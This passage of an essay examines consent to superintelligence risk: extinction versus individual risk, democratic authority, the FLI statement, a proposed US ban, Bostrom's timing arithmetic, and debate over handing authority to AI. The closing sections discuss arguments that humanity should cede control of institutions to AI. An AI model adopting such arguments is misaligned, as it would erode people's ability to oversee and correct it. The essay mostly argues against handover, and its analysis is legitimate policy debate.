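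However, a society can learn from independent accidents. After the first few thousand deaths, a government could withdraw the medical system, compensate the families and save most of the people who would have died later. Nobody could do this after extinction, and there would be no later generations. Bostrom (2003) calculated that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years to a utilitarian who counts possible future lives.

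For extinction, the second set of reasons seems stronger, even without counting people who may never be born. Most people want their children and the things they care about to outlast them, so if everyone died, each person would lose more than her own life. Regulators should therefore set a separate limit for shared catastrophes. If they only capped each individual's risk at 1 in 1,000, they would have to approve both systems.

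### What a majority may decide

Someone has to set those limits even though people disagree about them. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that democratic decisions have authority because they give everyone an equal say when people disagree about justice. A person who disobeys because she lost the vote puts her own judgment above everyone else's. But a majority loses this authority when it denies some citizens their basic rights, because it no longer treats them as equals.

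Deciding by vote works fairly well for a speed limit, because the losers can campaign for a lower one and the winners face the same risk from traffic. It works less well when the danger falls mainly on the losers, or when a bad decision would leave nobody alive to reverse it.

A national vote also excludes most of the people at risk. *The Right to AI* (2025) relies on a principle from democratic theory that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Americans make up only about 4% of the people whom a superintelligence built in California could kill. If the principle applies, a vote in Congress is not enough, however fair it is to Americans. But no world legislature exists, so requiring one to approve superintelligence would amount to a ban for the foreseeable future.

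Some would leave the decision to experts instead. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) discusses the related question of whether experts or the public should set the moral rules that AI follows. It adds that a procedure can claim to be democratic without giving people any real control. For imposed risks, it is probably best for scientists to estimate the danger and for the public to decide how much of it to accept.

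### Public consent to superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a short statement that divides the work in roughly this way. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably". The group's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, criticizes companies for pursuing the technology without "broad public consent". More than 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

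The two conditions protect people in different ways. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, its opponents would have some assurance that the majority was not simply gambling with their lives. Public buy-in would stop experts from imposing a world that most people did not want, even a safe one.

But the statement does not explain how to measure buy-in. If four-fifths of the world's population agreed, 1.6 billion people would still have refused. Polls can show that the public has not agreed so far. In figures quoted beneath *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), an online forum post, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Even if those figures changed, they would be weak evidence of consent, because people answer a pollster in seconds and cannot attach conditions. A referendum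 or one of the consent assemblies proposed for personal data would give people more time and more control over the terms.

In September 2026 the American politicians Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a stricter proposal. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying a system that could match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could disempower humanity. Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Sanders's Senate office describes the ban as permanent in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* and promises to seek international agreements.

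The October statement would let the public eventually approve superintelligence, but this bill has no such provision. A later Congress could repeal it, so "permanent" means only that supporters of superintelligence would have to win a vote first. The definition may be a bigger problem, because it includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach human level and so might cover AI that many people already use and want to keep. The bill has not become law.

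### People who would die because of a delay

A ban also affects people who never agreed to it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between dangerous surgery and a slower death, and he rejects the analogy to Russian roulette.

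He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and that success would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that everybody dies is *x*, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33% (1 − 40/60).

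The 97% figure is only the point at which average life expectancy stops rising, not a recommendation. People can reasonably refuse a bet that raises their life expectancy. Few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. When Bostrom accounts for this aversion to risk, the option of waiting, and progress in safety research, he often finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully.

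The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient risks only her own life and can refuse the operation, whereas a launch would risk everyone's life, including the lives of healthy people who wanted to wait.

Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch. Suppose the risk of death is 40% and success would add 20 years of life. A woman with 10 years left would expect 18 by launching (0.6 × 30), so she gains. Her grandson, with 60 years left, would expect 48 (0.6 × 80), so he loses. No launch date suits both of them, so any date society chooses imposes a loss on one of them that he or she might have refused.

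About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.78% of the world's eight billion people. If superintelligence would have saved them all, delaying it by a year would save more of the people now alive only if the delay cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.78 percentage points. Assuming that it would save everyone overstates the benefit of speed, because treatments would take time to reach people and would not prevent every death. Nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, but the required reduction is small compared with the risks that many researchers fear.

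The calculation also ignores future generations, as Bostrom's does. His 2003 argument, which counts them, supports enormous delays. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he says he would not endorse the narrower standpoint all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a better view. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

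A ban on AI does more than withhold help from the dying patient, because it stops others from helping him. This weakens the distinction some would draw between a government that fails to save him by delaying AI and a company that may kill people by launching it, though the distinction still has some force. If Bostrom is right that superintelligence resembles surgery, Nozick's rule about the driver suggests that a society that bans it for its own safety owes something to the patients who lose by the ban. If superintelligence is closer to Russian roulette, the society owes AI developers nothing, though it may still have ordinary duties to the sick. In either case, it could spend more on medical research and allow specialised medical AI. Bostrom says that a breakthrough against ageing, perhaps from such systems, would make a much longer delay worthwhile.

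Delays can also create new dangers. Bostrom warns that a pause could move the work to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes, and that enforcing it could require strong controls. A pause would therefore need careful design, and no available policy would spare people from risks they have refused.

### Handing decisions to AI

Even a perfectly safe superintelligence would raise a problem of consent if it ended up governing people. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it is irrational or even unethical for people to keep control. They compare this to self-driving cars,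 which people should use if the evidence shows they are safer.

The comparison is a good argument about driving. Someone who insists on driving herself when a computer would be safer puts pedestrians in extra danger, and they never agreed to that either. But a computer's driving skill doesn't qualify it to decide how many deaths a society should accept for faster roads, because that depends on values people disagree about.

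Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called a gradual handover to AI a "terrible idea". Amodei replied that such rivals talk about human control while building much the same products.

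Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, disputes the denial, citing Amodei's earlier writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, criticizes AI companies more generally, arguing that they know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan. The only less bad alternative he knows of is to avoid building superintelligence. If he is right, anyone who asks the public to approve superintelligence should explain that the public may also be approving a handover. Otherwise the public's agreement would be no better informed than that of the parents who skimmed the learning app's privacy policy.

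Many people in the industry may have given up on preventing AI from taking control of institutions. OpenAI's Dean Ball calls the expectation that it will do so a "silent consensus", and he thinks people share it because the outcome seems inevitable, whether or not they consider it good, as The Harvard Crimson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an AI developer who said that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome but that he could see no other option. Such resignation is not consent, and the public has even less influence over the outcome than this developer does.

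Even an informed majority might lack the right to approve a permanent handover of control to AI. Mill thought that nobody could validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. A majority that approved the handover would also be giving up the later freedom of the people who voted against it and of everyone born afterwards. It could more easily justify letting AI run a power grid for five years and then voting again, as long as engineers kept the skills and physical means to take the grid back.
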